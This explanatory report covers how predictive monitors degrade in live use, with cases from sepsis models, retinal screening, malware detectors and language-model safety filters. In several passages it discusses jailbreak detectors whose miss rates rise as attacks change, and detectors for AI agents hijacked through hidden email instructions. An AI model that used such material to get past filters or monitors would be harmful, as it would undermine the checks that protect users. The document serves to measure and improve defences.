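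Epic's own figures are not fully comparable with the independent team's. According to Michigan Medicine, Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently. The independent team did not rely solely on billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments.

That test excluded scores from after the onset of sepsis but kept those from between a doctor's first order and the official onset. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) excluded those scores as well in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and treated four kinds of order as signs that staff suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, and a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of the stays with sepsis,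 at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before that point.

They then evaluated the same model on the same group of patients with three different cut-off times.

| Scores included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
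| Before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The AUROC falls from very good to no better than guessing, although the model is unchanged. Tuttle and colleagues note that AUROCs in published external tests of this model range from 0.47 to 0.83. Differences between hospitals must explain part of that range, but the choice of cut-off alone can produce one at least as wide.

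Blood culture orders affected the AUROC most. It was 0.53 when the researchers excluded only the scores that followed a culture order, and 0.61 when they excluded only those that followed an order for fluids. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection, so an order is good evidence of that suspicion. Donna Tjandra, one of the researchers, warned in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that scores produced after that point can make a model look strong without reflecting what would help clinicians.

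### How much of the score was borrowed

An AUROC of 0.47 does not prove that the model only copied doctors. Predicting earlier is harder for any model because less has happened by then. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when they met the criteria.

Kamran and colleagues checked this with their own simple model, which used only vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic details and past visits, with no orders. Its AUROC was 0.60 before the criteria were met and 0.51 before the first sign of suspicion, a fall of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. If the simple model's fall reflects how much harder early prediction is, that difficulty accounts for about three-fifths of Epic's loss, and dependence on doctors' orders accounts for the rest. This split is rough because nurses' assessments can also reflect worry about a patient,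 so the simple model may have some leakage too.

The researchers used each model's highest score in the period that counted for each stay, which probably lowered both models' results. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and could accumulate far more scores, giving them more chances of a high one. This may be why Epic's model came out slightly below 0.5, so that result doesn't establish that the model systematically gave higher scores to the wrong patients.

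Still, even the model without orders performed close to chance before doctors acted. Removing the leaky inputs from Epic's model would have made its score less misleading but might not have made the model useful. Patients whom doctors had not yet recognised may have shown few signs in the data that either model used. The main weakness of the study is that orders are an imperfect sign of suspicion, since doctors also give fluids and antibiotics for other reasons.

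Dutta and colleagues note that Epic released the second version of its model in November 2022. This version is no longer trained on billing codes, but it still uses drugs and procedures as inputs, so its predictions can reflect decisions doctors have already made.

### Photographs that the model could not read

Live inputs can also be lower in quality than stored ones. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness, on stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The system had an AUROC of 0.987 for disease that needs a specialist's attention. It caught 97% of such cases, compared with 73% for the programme's own graders.

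Those figures exclude 4,595 of the 29,943 photographs (15%) because the algorithm, the local grader or both had judged them unreadable. The researchers acknowledged that leaving these out may have inflated the results.

Google then put the system into 11 Thai clinics, where Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed the nurses who used it (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain quality, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. In some clinics they worked with the ceiling lights on, according to the computer scientist Andrew Ng in *From Proof of Concept to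 Production*. One nurse who could not get a single clean picture took two partial ones and wanted a diagnosis from the combination.

Slow connections also caused problems. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and that one nurse said the clinic had screened only 10 patients in its first two hours.

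Accuracy statistics can omit photographs rejected as unreadable, because these count as neither hits nor misses. For example, a system might catch 91% of disease and wrongly flag 5% of healthy patients on readable photographs, while a fifth of both sick and healthy patients have no readable photograph. If the clinic sends those patients home, the system catches only 73% of all disease. If the clinic refers them all to a specialist, the figure rises to 93%, but 24% of healthy patients get a needless referral. The AUROC on readable photographs is the same in both cases.

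The Thai clinics at first referred these patients, who had to travel to another clinic on another day. This frustrated nurses when they could see no sign of disease in the image. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team later had eye specialists review the rejected images and the patient's records before any referral.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, found that the system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases. Specialists who checked the same images caught 84.8%, with about as many false alarms. An earlier test on good photographs had predicted reasonably well how the system would read such photographs, but it could not predict how many of them a busy clinic would produce, although the 15% that the 2019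 study set aside gave some indication.

### Checking each input

These cases suggest that readers of a retrospective result should ask whether every input was available, in that form, at the moment of prediction.

To tell whether a live monitor could have used an entry in a medical record, developers need to know when the event happened, when the model could first have read the entry, and whether anyone changed it afterwards. Many archives store only the time of the event. Michigan's medication history and late laboratory flags were not available when the model needed them, and the ward codes and blurred Thai photographs were in the wrong form.

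An antibiotic order is a valid input if inputs only have to be available when the model runs. Inputs to a safety monitor should be available earlier, while a warning could still tell the doctor something new, and an antibiotic order comes too late for that. Developers can repeat the test that Kamran and colleagues ran, which needs only the order times, to see how much of the AUROC remains when predictions made after the order are excluded.

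Late and overwritten entries are harder to check, because the original values may no longer exist. Ötles and colleagues want hospital databases to preserve what they contained at every moment, as a system at Netflix does for the data behind its recommendations. A hospital without such a system can save the model's inputs each time it runs and compare them with the archive later. At Michigan, most changes to the archive came within 30 days of a patient's discharge, so the comparison need not take long.

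## Changes in the population and over time

At Michigan, the infection model ranked patients almost as well a year later, but its scores had risen. A change in the population can harm ranking, calibration or both, depending on which part of the data has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* stand for a monitor's inputs and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 for a dangerous case and 0 for a harmless one. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome. It can be split in two ways:

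P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y)

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of cases that arrive. Prior probability shift is a change in P(y), the prevalence. Concept shift is a change in P(y given x), the risk among cases with the same inputs. These are the standard names, and *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) uses them.

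The effects on a model follow from an observation in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024). AUROC depends only on how inputs are distributed within the positive cases and within the negative cases, P(x given y), while calibration depends on the risk at given inputs, P(y given x).

| What changes | What stays fixed | Ranking (AUROC) | Calibration |
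|---|---|---|---|
| P(x) | P(y given x) | Usually changes, up or down | Stays perfect if it was perfect |
| P(y) | P(x given y) | Intact | Breaks |
| P(y given x) | P(x) | Usually breaks | Breaks |

P(x) changes, for example, when a diabetes clinic adopts a model that family doctors use to predict heart attacks from age and diabetes. A 60-year-old with diabetes may have the same risk in both places, in which case the predicted risks are still right. But diabetes no longer helps to rank patients, because everyone at the clinic has it. A language-model filter could have the same problem if a chatbot became popular with biology students. Their harmless questions about pathogens look more like dangerous requests than questions about recipes and emails do, so the filter's AUROC would fall even though no particular question had become more dangerous.

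When a model for detecting strokes on brain scans moves from a general hospital to a specialised stroke centre, P(y) changes because more of the patients there have had a stroke, but a stroke looks the same on the scan. Van Amsterdam simulated a similar case with a test result that is on average one standard deviation higher in sick people. The test's AUROC is 0.76 whether 20% or 50% of patients are sick. A result halfway between the two averages doesn't change a patient's probability of being sick, so the right prediction is the prevalence. A model developed where 20% of patients are sick would predict 20% for that patient, even in a place where the true risk is 50%.

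For a language model, P(y) might fall because the company bans many abusive accounts and harmful requests of every kind become rarer. The filter would rank requests as well as before, but its probabilities would be too high. Developers who know the new prevalence can correct this by multiplying the odds of every prediction by the same number.

P(y given x) can change because people label cases differently. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, report that recorded delirium became more common as hospital staff made more effort to recognise it. The same patient was then more likely to be recorded as having delirium. Labels for a filter change in a similar way when a company tightens its usage policy, because a request that it used to allow is now a violation.

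Real changes usually combine more than one kind of change. The guarantee for P(x) applies only to a perfectly calibrated model and to kinds of input that were present in the training data. Training cannot calibrate a filter for types of attack that did not yet exist.

Some empirical evidence supports the theory. Diagnostic models mostly infer a disease from its effects, such as symptoms, so a new mix of patients mainly changes P(y) and should not change the AUROC. Models that predict future events mostly use causes, such as age and cholesterol, so a new mix changes P(x) and should change the AUROC. In the Tufts registry, the variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as large for models of future events as for diagnostic models. But only 16 of the 1,170 external tests were of diagnostic models, and the registry had no usable figures on calibration. Many models also use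 both causes and effects, such as a sepsis monitor that uses age and temperature, and don't fit neatly into either case.

### How much a few years cost

The loss in performance over several years varies widely between tasks. Two collections of test data from the early 2020s show the range, though the models tested are now old. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, using five datasets and six tasks. They reported an average drop of 20%. The table gives their results for ordinary training as percent accuracy, except for deaths, which are given as AUROC times 100.

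| Task | Earlier years | Later years | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of pupils in yearbook photographs | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Readmission within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Topic of a news article, from its headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Field of a scientific paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |

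These losses average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. The 20% figure must include results from outside this table, perhaps from the 12 other training methods the team tried, none of which was consistently better.

Models for some tasks lose little accuracy over time. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, trained a language model on a million Yelp reviews from 2006 to 2013 to predict the number of stars from the text. On reviews from 2014 to 2019, it was at most 3.1 percentage points less accurate in any year than a model trained on reviews from that period. For Amazon reviews, the largest gap was 1.1 points. People probably use much the same words to praise and criticise restaurants from one decade to the next.

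Neither collection is strong evidence about a typical task, because Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets on which performance dropped substantially, and Koh and colleagues did the same for their main collection. Koh and colleagues put the review results in an appendix on shifts that lowered performance only slightly.

The Yelp result also depends on the comparison used. The model's accuracy was 71.4% on its own training reviews and 76.0% on the later ones, which were apparently easier, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown an improvement. The loss appeared only in comparison with a model trained on the later reviews.

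Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, applied the same idea to two of the Wild-Time datasets, the yearbook photographs and the satellite images. They divided an older model's accuracy by that of a model trained on data from the test period. Around 1970, one yearbook model's accuracy fell from 99% to 77%, which was still about 90% of a newly trained model's accuracy. A new model would therefore have scored about 86%. On these figures, the older model lost roughly 13 of the 22 points because the photographs had become harder to classify, and 9 because it was out of date.

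On the satellite images, ordinary models kept about 75% of the achievable accuracy, so being out of date mattered more. Iovine and colleagues suggest that the Wild-Time gap often reflects slow adaptation rather than a complete failure to generalise. That is encouraging for a model that its developers keep retraining, but a monitor that they train only once does not adapt.

The large loss in predicting deaths may simply be due to a change in how the hospital coded its records. Yao and colleagues used diagnosis and treatment codes from MIMIC-IV, the records of a Boston hospital, and trained on data from 2008 to 2013. In 2015 the hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which has about five times as many codes.

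Fernández-Narro and colleagues examined this change in 239,246 admissions to the same hospital. They trained a separate model for each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested it on all 12 years. They also measured how much the data differed between years, without using any model's predictions. Both methods split the years into nearly the same two groups, one before the new codes and one after. Models generally did best on years from their own group. The match was statistically significant for almost every performance measure.

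The share of patients who died stayed at about 3%, so P(y) had not changed. P(x) had changed because some conditions and procedures ended up in different categories than before, even though the researchers had mapped both sets of codes to common categories. P(y given x) had also changed, since some categories were now more or less strongly associated with death, and both changes could happen without any change in the patients.

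The study covers one abrupt event at one hospital, and anonymisation makes each date uncertain by up to a year. It shows that a measured shift can coincide with a loss of performance. The 12 yearly data points cannot establish whether the same measurements would give early warning of a gradual decline.

### Stable ranking and more alarms

A model's AUROC can also stay stable for years while its alarms become less useful. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues, some of whom worked on the German live tests, built models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two German hospitals. They trained the models on records from earlier years and tested them on stored records from later years, up to 2021. AUROC did not differ significantly between years for any model at either hospital. The table shows the first and last test years at one of them, a community hospital.

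| | Patients with the condition, 2018 → 2021 | Patients with an alert | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 14.6% → 17.6% | 22.4% → 26.6% | 0.905 → 0.907 |
| Delirium | 2.2% → 2.6% | 10.8% → 15.4% | 0.976 → 0.962 |
| Sepsis | 1.7% → 1.7% | 11.9% → 17.2% | 0.963 → 0.956 |

Sepsis alerts rose by 45% although sepsis did not become more common. Even if the model had caught every case, its positive predictive value would have been at most 14% in 2018 and 10% in 2021.

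A change in prevalence alone cannot explain this, because it would not change the false positive rate. The researchers point to the patients' records, which contained more observations every year. Longer records probably raised the scores of sick and healthy patients alike, which would push more patients over a fixed threshold without changing their ranking. But records also grew longer at the second hospital, a heart and diabetes centre, where sepsis alerts stayed between 12% and 13%. Covid-19 is not a good explanation either, since the rise at the community hospital began before the pandemic.

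Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis but not for kidney injury. The researchers suspect this is because of how the labels are defined. Kidney injury is defined by a fixed rule based on laboratory values, while the other two labels come from the codes that hospitals assign at discharge, and coding habits change. The researchers also tested whether the kidney model looked stable only because it had more data and more cases, but it still showed no shift when they reduced both.

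Van Amsterdam would find it fairly reassuring if only one of AUROC and calibration changed between earlier and later patients. This would mean that the population has changed and the model still performs as well as before on the other measure. If neither changes, the later patients may have been too similar to the earlier ones to test the model.

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues conclude that the models remained just as useful to clinicians, because their net benefit did not change significantly. Net benefit is the number of correct alarms minus the number of false ones, with the false alarms weighted according to the threshold. At the hospital's sepsis threshold of 2.67%, one correct alarm offsets about 36 false ones, so five extra false alarms per 100 patients barely change the net benefit. The nurses who have to answer those alarms might weigh them differently. The study scored patients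 only at discharge, so it provides little evidence about whether early warnings were equally stable.

### Detectors whose targets adapt

Malware authors try to avoid detection, whereas patients do not try to avoid a sepsis diagnosis. *DRMD* (2025), a paper on detecting Android malware, describes how developers of harmless apps add new features while malware authors make their programs look more like harmless apps.

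Researchers had reported nearly perfect detectors for such malware. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, suspected that the tests inflated these results. They retested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of which were malware. The usual test splits the apps at random, so a detector trains on some apps that are newer than ones it is tested on. The researchers compared this with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in the extended version of *TESSERACT*, repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, with DREBIN and a deep-learning detector that uses the same inputs.

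Both teams report the F1 score, which is high only if PPV and sensitivity are both high:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

| Apps | Detector | F1, dates mixed | F1, trained on 2014 and tested later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 2014–2016 | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 2014–2018 | DREBIN | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 2014–2018 | Deep learning | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Splitting malware samples at random, regardless of date, inflates a detector's test score because malware comes in families of closely related programs. The training set is likely to include at least one member of every family, and the detector then recognises its relatives in the test set. In real use, new families appear that were not in the training set.

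Pendlebury and colleagues found a related problem in datasets that take malware and harmless apps from different years. A detector can do well on these by recognising an app's age, for instance from Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written. They propose three rules for a fair test. All training apps must be older than all test apps, the malware and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates, and the share of malware must be realistic. Breaking the last rule can hide the effect of time almost completely. When 90% of both training and test apps were malware, DREBIN's F1 in the time-ordered test was 0.94 instead of 0.58.

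A bad test can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong product. MaMaDroid had the highest published score, an F1 of up to 0.99, but did worst in the time-ordered test. The deep-learning detector did best in that test, with 0.64, but fell behind DREBIN on the longer dataset, so a single time-ordered test does not reliably rank detectors either.

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, found a similar decline over a much longer period. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on apps up to 2025. One detector, which applied decision trees to an app's code and permissions, had an F1 of 0.92 in 2014, 0.40 in 2016–2017 and 0.36 on average from 2018 onwards. Its AUROC fell much less, and was 0.98, 0.82 and 0.84 in the same periods. Much of the drop in F1 may therefore come from a threshold that no longer suited the scores, though F1 also depends on the proportion of malware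 in each year's sample.

Regular retraining helped but did not prevent a decline. A different detector, which received labels for 400 new apps a month, had an F1 of 0.96 in 2014, 0.87 in 2016–2017 and 0.71 after that.

Adversaries cause only part of this. Kamol and colleagues found that the harmless apps had drifted further from their 2013 form than the malware had, probably because Android and the tools for writing apps had changed. The amount of drift also varies between kinds of malware. Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows malware and in malicious PDF files.

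Filters for language models also face adversaries. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, and then left the detector unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The miss rate is the share of jailbreaks that the detector fails to catch, so the rise came from a change in what the jailbreaks looked like, not in how many there were.

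### What a split by date can reveal

A test on data split by date can detect all three kinds of shift if they were under way when the archive was collected and if testers also check calibration and the number of alarms at a fixed threshold. At the German community hospital, the AUROC alone would not have revealed the shift. Testers should also train a second model on the later period, as Koh and colleagues did, to tell whether the first model is outdated or the later cases are harder. They should use several cut-off dates, because the result depends on what changed between the training and test periods.

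If a hospital starts to record delirium more often, the model's measured performance on later cases may fall because the labels have changed. A test on those cases cannot show whether the model has become worse at finding delirious patients or the hospital has changed what it counts as delirium.

Such a test cannot detect infrastructure shift, show how the monitor would perform at another hospital, or predict an abrupt event after the last date in the archive. At the Boston hospital, a test that ended in 2014 would not have shown the effect that the new codes would have a year later.

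Malware archives are always somewhat out of date. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus programs' verdicts on whether an app is malicious take about a year to stabilize, so the newest attacks have the least reliable labels.

Archived attacks also cannot show how attackers will respond to a new monitor, because the people who wrote them were trying to get past whatever defences existed at the time. Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers do not know about the detector, so their miss rate of 5.5% is probably optimistic for a filter that attackers can probe and work around.

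## Thresholds, rare events and false alarms

Sepsis alerts at the German community hospital rose by 45% while the AUROC hardly changed. This is possible because a monitor raises alarms at one threshold, whereas the AUROC averages over all thresholds. Whether staff can cope with the alarms depends on the error rates at the chosen threshold and on how rare the dangerous event is.

### From error rates to PPV

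Take N cases, of which a share π is dangerous. A monitor with sensitivity Se correctly flags Se × π × N of them. The remaining (1 − π) × N cases are harmless, and a monitor with false positive rate FPR wrongly flags FPR × (1 − π) × N of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives the PPV. N cancels, which leaves

PPV = (Se × π) / (Se × π + FPR × (1 − π))

Suppose a filter screens a million messages to a language model, 1 in 10,000 of them is dangerous, and the filter catches 90% of those. The table shows the result for two false positive rates.

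| | FPR 0.05% | FPR 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | about 500 | about 3,800 |
| PPV | 15% | 2.3% |

The example is hypothetical, but its two rates match those that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports for refusals of harmless requests by two generations of its filters. Only about one in 7 alarms from the better filter would be for a dangerous message, and one in 43 from the worse filter, even though the worse filter passes 99.6% of harmless messages.

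The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds that an alarm is correct = (Se / FPR) × π / (1 − π)

The likelihood ratio (Se / FPR) is 1,800 for the first filter and 237 for the second. The odds that a random message is dangerous are 1 to 9,999, so an alarm is more likely to be right than wrong only if the ratio exceeds 9,999. At a sensitivity of 90%, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.009%. Higher sensitivity hardly helps. If the first filter caught all 100 dangerous messages, its PPV would rise only from 15% to 17%.

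OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares detecting users in a mental health crisis to testing for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so it does not show how the PPV falls as events become rarer. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violence, estimates that a tool with an AUROC of 0.70 has a PPV of about 70% if half of the people assessed become violent, 25% if a tenth do and 10% if 3% do. The last two figures seem to depend on users raising the threshold as violence becomes rarer. At an unchanged threshold, the formula gives 21% and 7%.

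Developers usually test AI monitors on data in which danger is common. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined 11 evaluations of detectors meant to catch AI agents that an attacker has taken over, for instance with instructions hidden in an email. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. One of the team's own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, with a sensitivity of 77% and a false positive rate of 19%. About half of its test cases were attacks, so roughly 80% of its alarms were correct. This share, the PPV, would fall to 7.6% if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, and to 0.4% if they hijacked 0.1%.

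These calculations assume that the false positive rate stays the same in live use, but that rate depends on which harmless cases the monitor receives. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of those that were hard to tell from attacks. At a prevalence of 2%, its PPV would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard to tell from attacks. A PPV calculated for a new setting is therefore reliable only to the extent that the harmless cases in the test resemble those in that setting.

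### AUROC at a strict threshold

When danger is rare, a monitor needs a strict threshold to limit false alarms, and a small fall in AUROC can then greatly reduce the share of dangerous cases it catches. Calculating that reduction requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The most common assumption is that harmless and dangerous cases each have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation.

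Let *d* be the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The difference between a random dangerous score and a random harmless one has an average of *d* and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

*Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* derives the sensitivity at any false positive rate from the same assumption:

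sensitivity = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + d)

An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a *d* of 2.33. A threshold that only 1% of harmless cases exceed lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average score, which is also the average score of the dangerous cases, so the monitor misses half of the dangerous cases. With an AUROC of 0.91, *d* is 1.90, so the same threshold lies 0.43 standard deviations above the dangerous cases' average and the monitor misses more than half of them.

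| AUROC | Sensitivity at FPR 10% | at FPR 1% | at FPR 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 85% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.91 | 73% | 33% | 8% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 13% | 2% |

The average intensive-care model's AUROC fell by about as much at a new hospital as a drop from 0.95 to 0.91. With that drop, a model loses a seventh of its detections at a false positive rate of 10%, a third at 1% and half at 0.05%. On the same assumptions, the two filters in the worked example would need AUROCs of 0.9994 and 0.9974. Both round to 1.00, but one filter's PPV is more than six times the other's.

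The table also assumes that someone adjusts the threshold to keep the false positive rate constant. If the threshold stays the same, a fall in AUROC may produce extra false alarms instead of extra misses.

*Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* warns that real scores need not be normal, but the formula does fairly well on some real monitors. For the second Epic sepsis model at four health systems, it predicts sensitivities of 59% to 63% from the AUROCs and false positive rates, and the actual sensitivity was 60% at each. The formula underestimated the sensitivity of a monitor for high-stakes messages that Gao (2026) tested in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. That monitor combined an activation probe with a simpler classifier based on the words in the message. It had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of the high-stakes messages at a false positive rate of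 0.7%, where the formula predicts 48%.

Gao had aimed for a false positive rate of at most 5%, so the threshold was stricter than it needed to be. That was the price of setting it from only 69 harmless cases. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below a limit α, a developer who places the threshold at the highest harmless score needs at least

m = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

independent harmless cases. That is 59 cases for a limit of 5%, but about 6,000 for a limit of 0.05%. In one of Gao's tests there were only 23, too few to set any threshold even for a 10% limit. The guarantee also fails if the live cases differ from those used to set the threshold. In a test on hijacked agents, thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced 19% to 20%.

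The monitor with the highest AUROC can perform worse at the threshold in use. Gao retrained a monitor that predicts whether a language model will refuse a request, this time rewarding good ranking only at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for a 10% false positive limit, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt for a 5% limit lowered sensitivity from 72% to 57%. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that letting a language model reason before it judges a text improves its average accuracy but can lower its sensitivity at strict thresholds.

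One partial remedy is to calculate the AUROC with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) does this for rates from 0.1% to 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as that from 1% to 10%. Sensitivity at a single strict threshold is easier to interpret but noisy, because it depends on a few extreme scores.

### The second Epic sepsis model

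The largest test of the second Epic sepsis model shows that a model can still rank patients well in live use even when its thresholds do not transfer. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital stays, including emergency visits, at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. Each system had first retrained the model on its own past patients. To compare the systems, the researchers found the threshold at each one that caught 60% of the stays with sepsis.

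| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate per stay | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV within four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

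Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites. In live use, the AUROC was just below that range at Michigan, within it at Oregon and above it at the other two live sites. Unlike the first version of the model, this one showed no general gap between test and live AUROCs.

Local retraining may be one reason, but the study cannot show how much it helped, because none of its four systems used the model without it. The Tufts hospitals used the version without retraining and got an AUROC per stay of 0.86, so retraining is probably not the whole explanation. The new design also seems better. The first version kept running silently at all four systems, and its AUROC there was only 0.65 to 0.84.

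The second version also depends less on doctors' suspicions, which had inflated the first version's results. When Wong and colleagues excluded scores calculated after the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. The evidence from Mass General Brigham is less clear. Dutta and colleagues found no fall when they excluded scores calculated after orders for cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores calculated after the first lactate order.

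Although the model ranked patients well at all four systems, no single threshold would have suited them all. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of the stays with sepsis, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer there, perhaps far fewer. Michigan's threshold would have caught more at Emory, but with more false alarms. Each system had trained its own copy of the model, so a score of 30 may not mean the same risk at two of them. A hospital that retrains the model has to choose its threshold again, even if the new version ranks patients just as well.

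Even one health system may need more than one threshold. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all stays and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. This balance is also a questionable goal when danger is rare, because it gives a percentage point of the false positive rate the same weight as a percentage point of sensitivity, although stays without sepsis outnumbered those with it by 33 to 1. A threshold of 9 caught 82% of the stays with sepsis, but it flagged 21% of all stays, and only 11% of the flagged stays had sepsis.

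A higher AUROC did not guarantee a higher PPV either. MetroHealth had the best AUROC and the lowest false positive rate, but its alarms were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

The sensitivity of 60% leaves out some patients. The researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet, because these scores are unreliable. This excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 54% of all cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan. No model could have given these patients much warning, but a hospital using this one would get alarms for fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

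### What counts as a case

The last row of the table has much lower PPVs because it counts every score, not every stay, as a case. An alarm is correct only if sepsis begins within the next four hours. Sepsis occurred in 4.1% of stays at Michigan, but the published rates imply that it began within four hours after only about one score in 400. Across the four systems, staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 alarms to find one that was correct.

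If an alarm counts as correct when sepsis occurs at any later point in the stay, the PPV per score rises to between 13% and 26%. The AUROC falls from 0.75–0.86 for the next four hours to 0.72–0.83 for the rest of the stay. Predicting sepsis several days ahead is harder, but a longer period contains more cases, so more of the alarms are correct.

Sensitivity also depends on whether it is measured per stay or per score. The thresholds that caught 60% of septic stays flagged only 25% to 44% of the scores in the four hours before sepsis, because a stay counts as caught if a single score crosses the threshold.

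The difference between units of analysis was even larger at the Tufts hospitals, where Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 per stay but only 0.62 per prediction of sepsis in the next eight hours. The second figure averages the AUROCs for each hour after admission, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

The per-stay figure is higher partly because selecting scores with hindsight removes septic patients' earlier false alarms from the results. Patients without sepsis could have a false alarm at any time, but half of them left within 4.7 hours, which gave the model little opportunity to raise one. The median stay with sepsis, by contrast, lasted 6.8 days.

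Not every study finds such a large difference. A locally trained model at Mass General Brigham, also predicting sepsis within eight hours, had an AUROC of 0.89 per stay and 0.84 per prediction. Local training may have helped, and the method of analysis probably matters too. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay. An analysis that pools all hours also rewards a model for giving higher scores soon after admission, when most sepsis begins, but this does little to help a nurse decide which of today's patients to see first. The figure of 0.62 therefore comes from a harsher test than most, at one hospital group that had not retrained the model.

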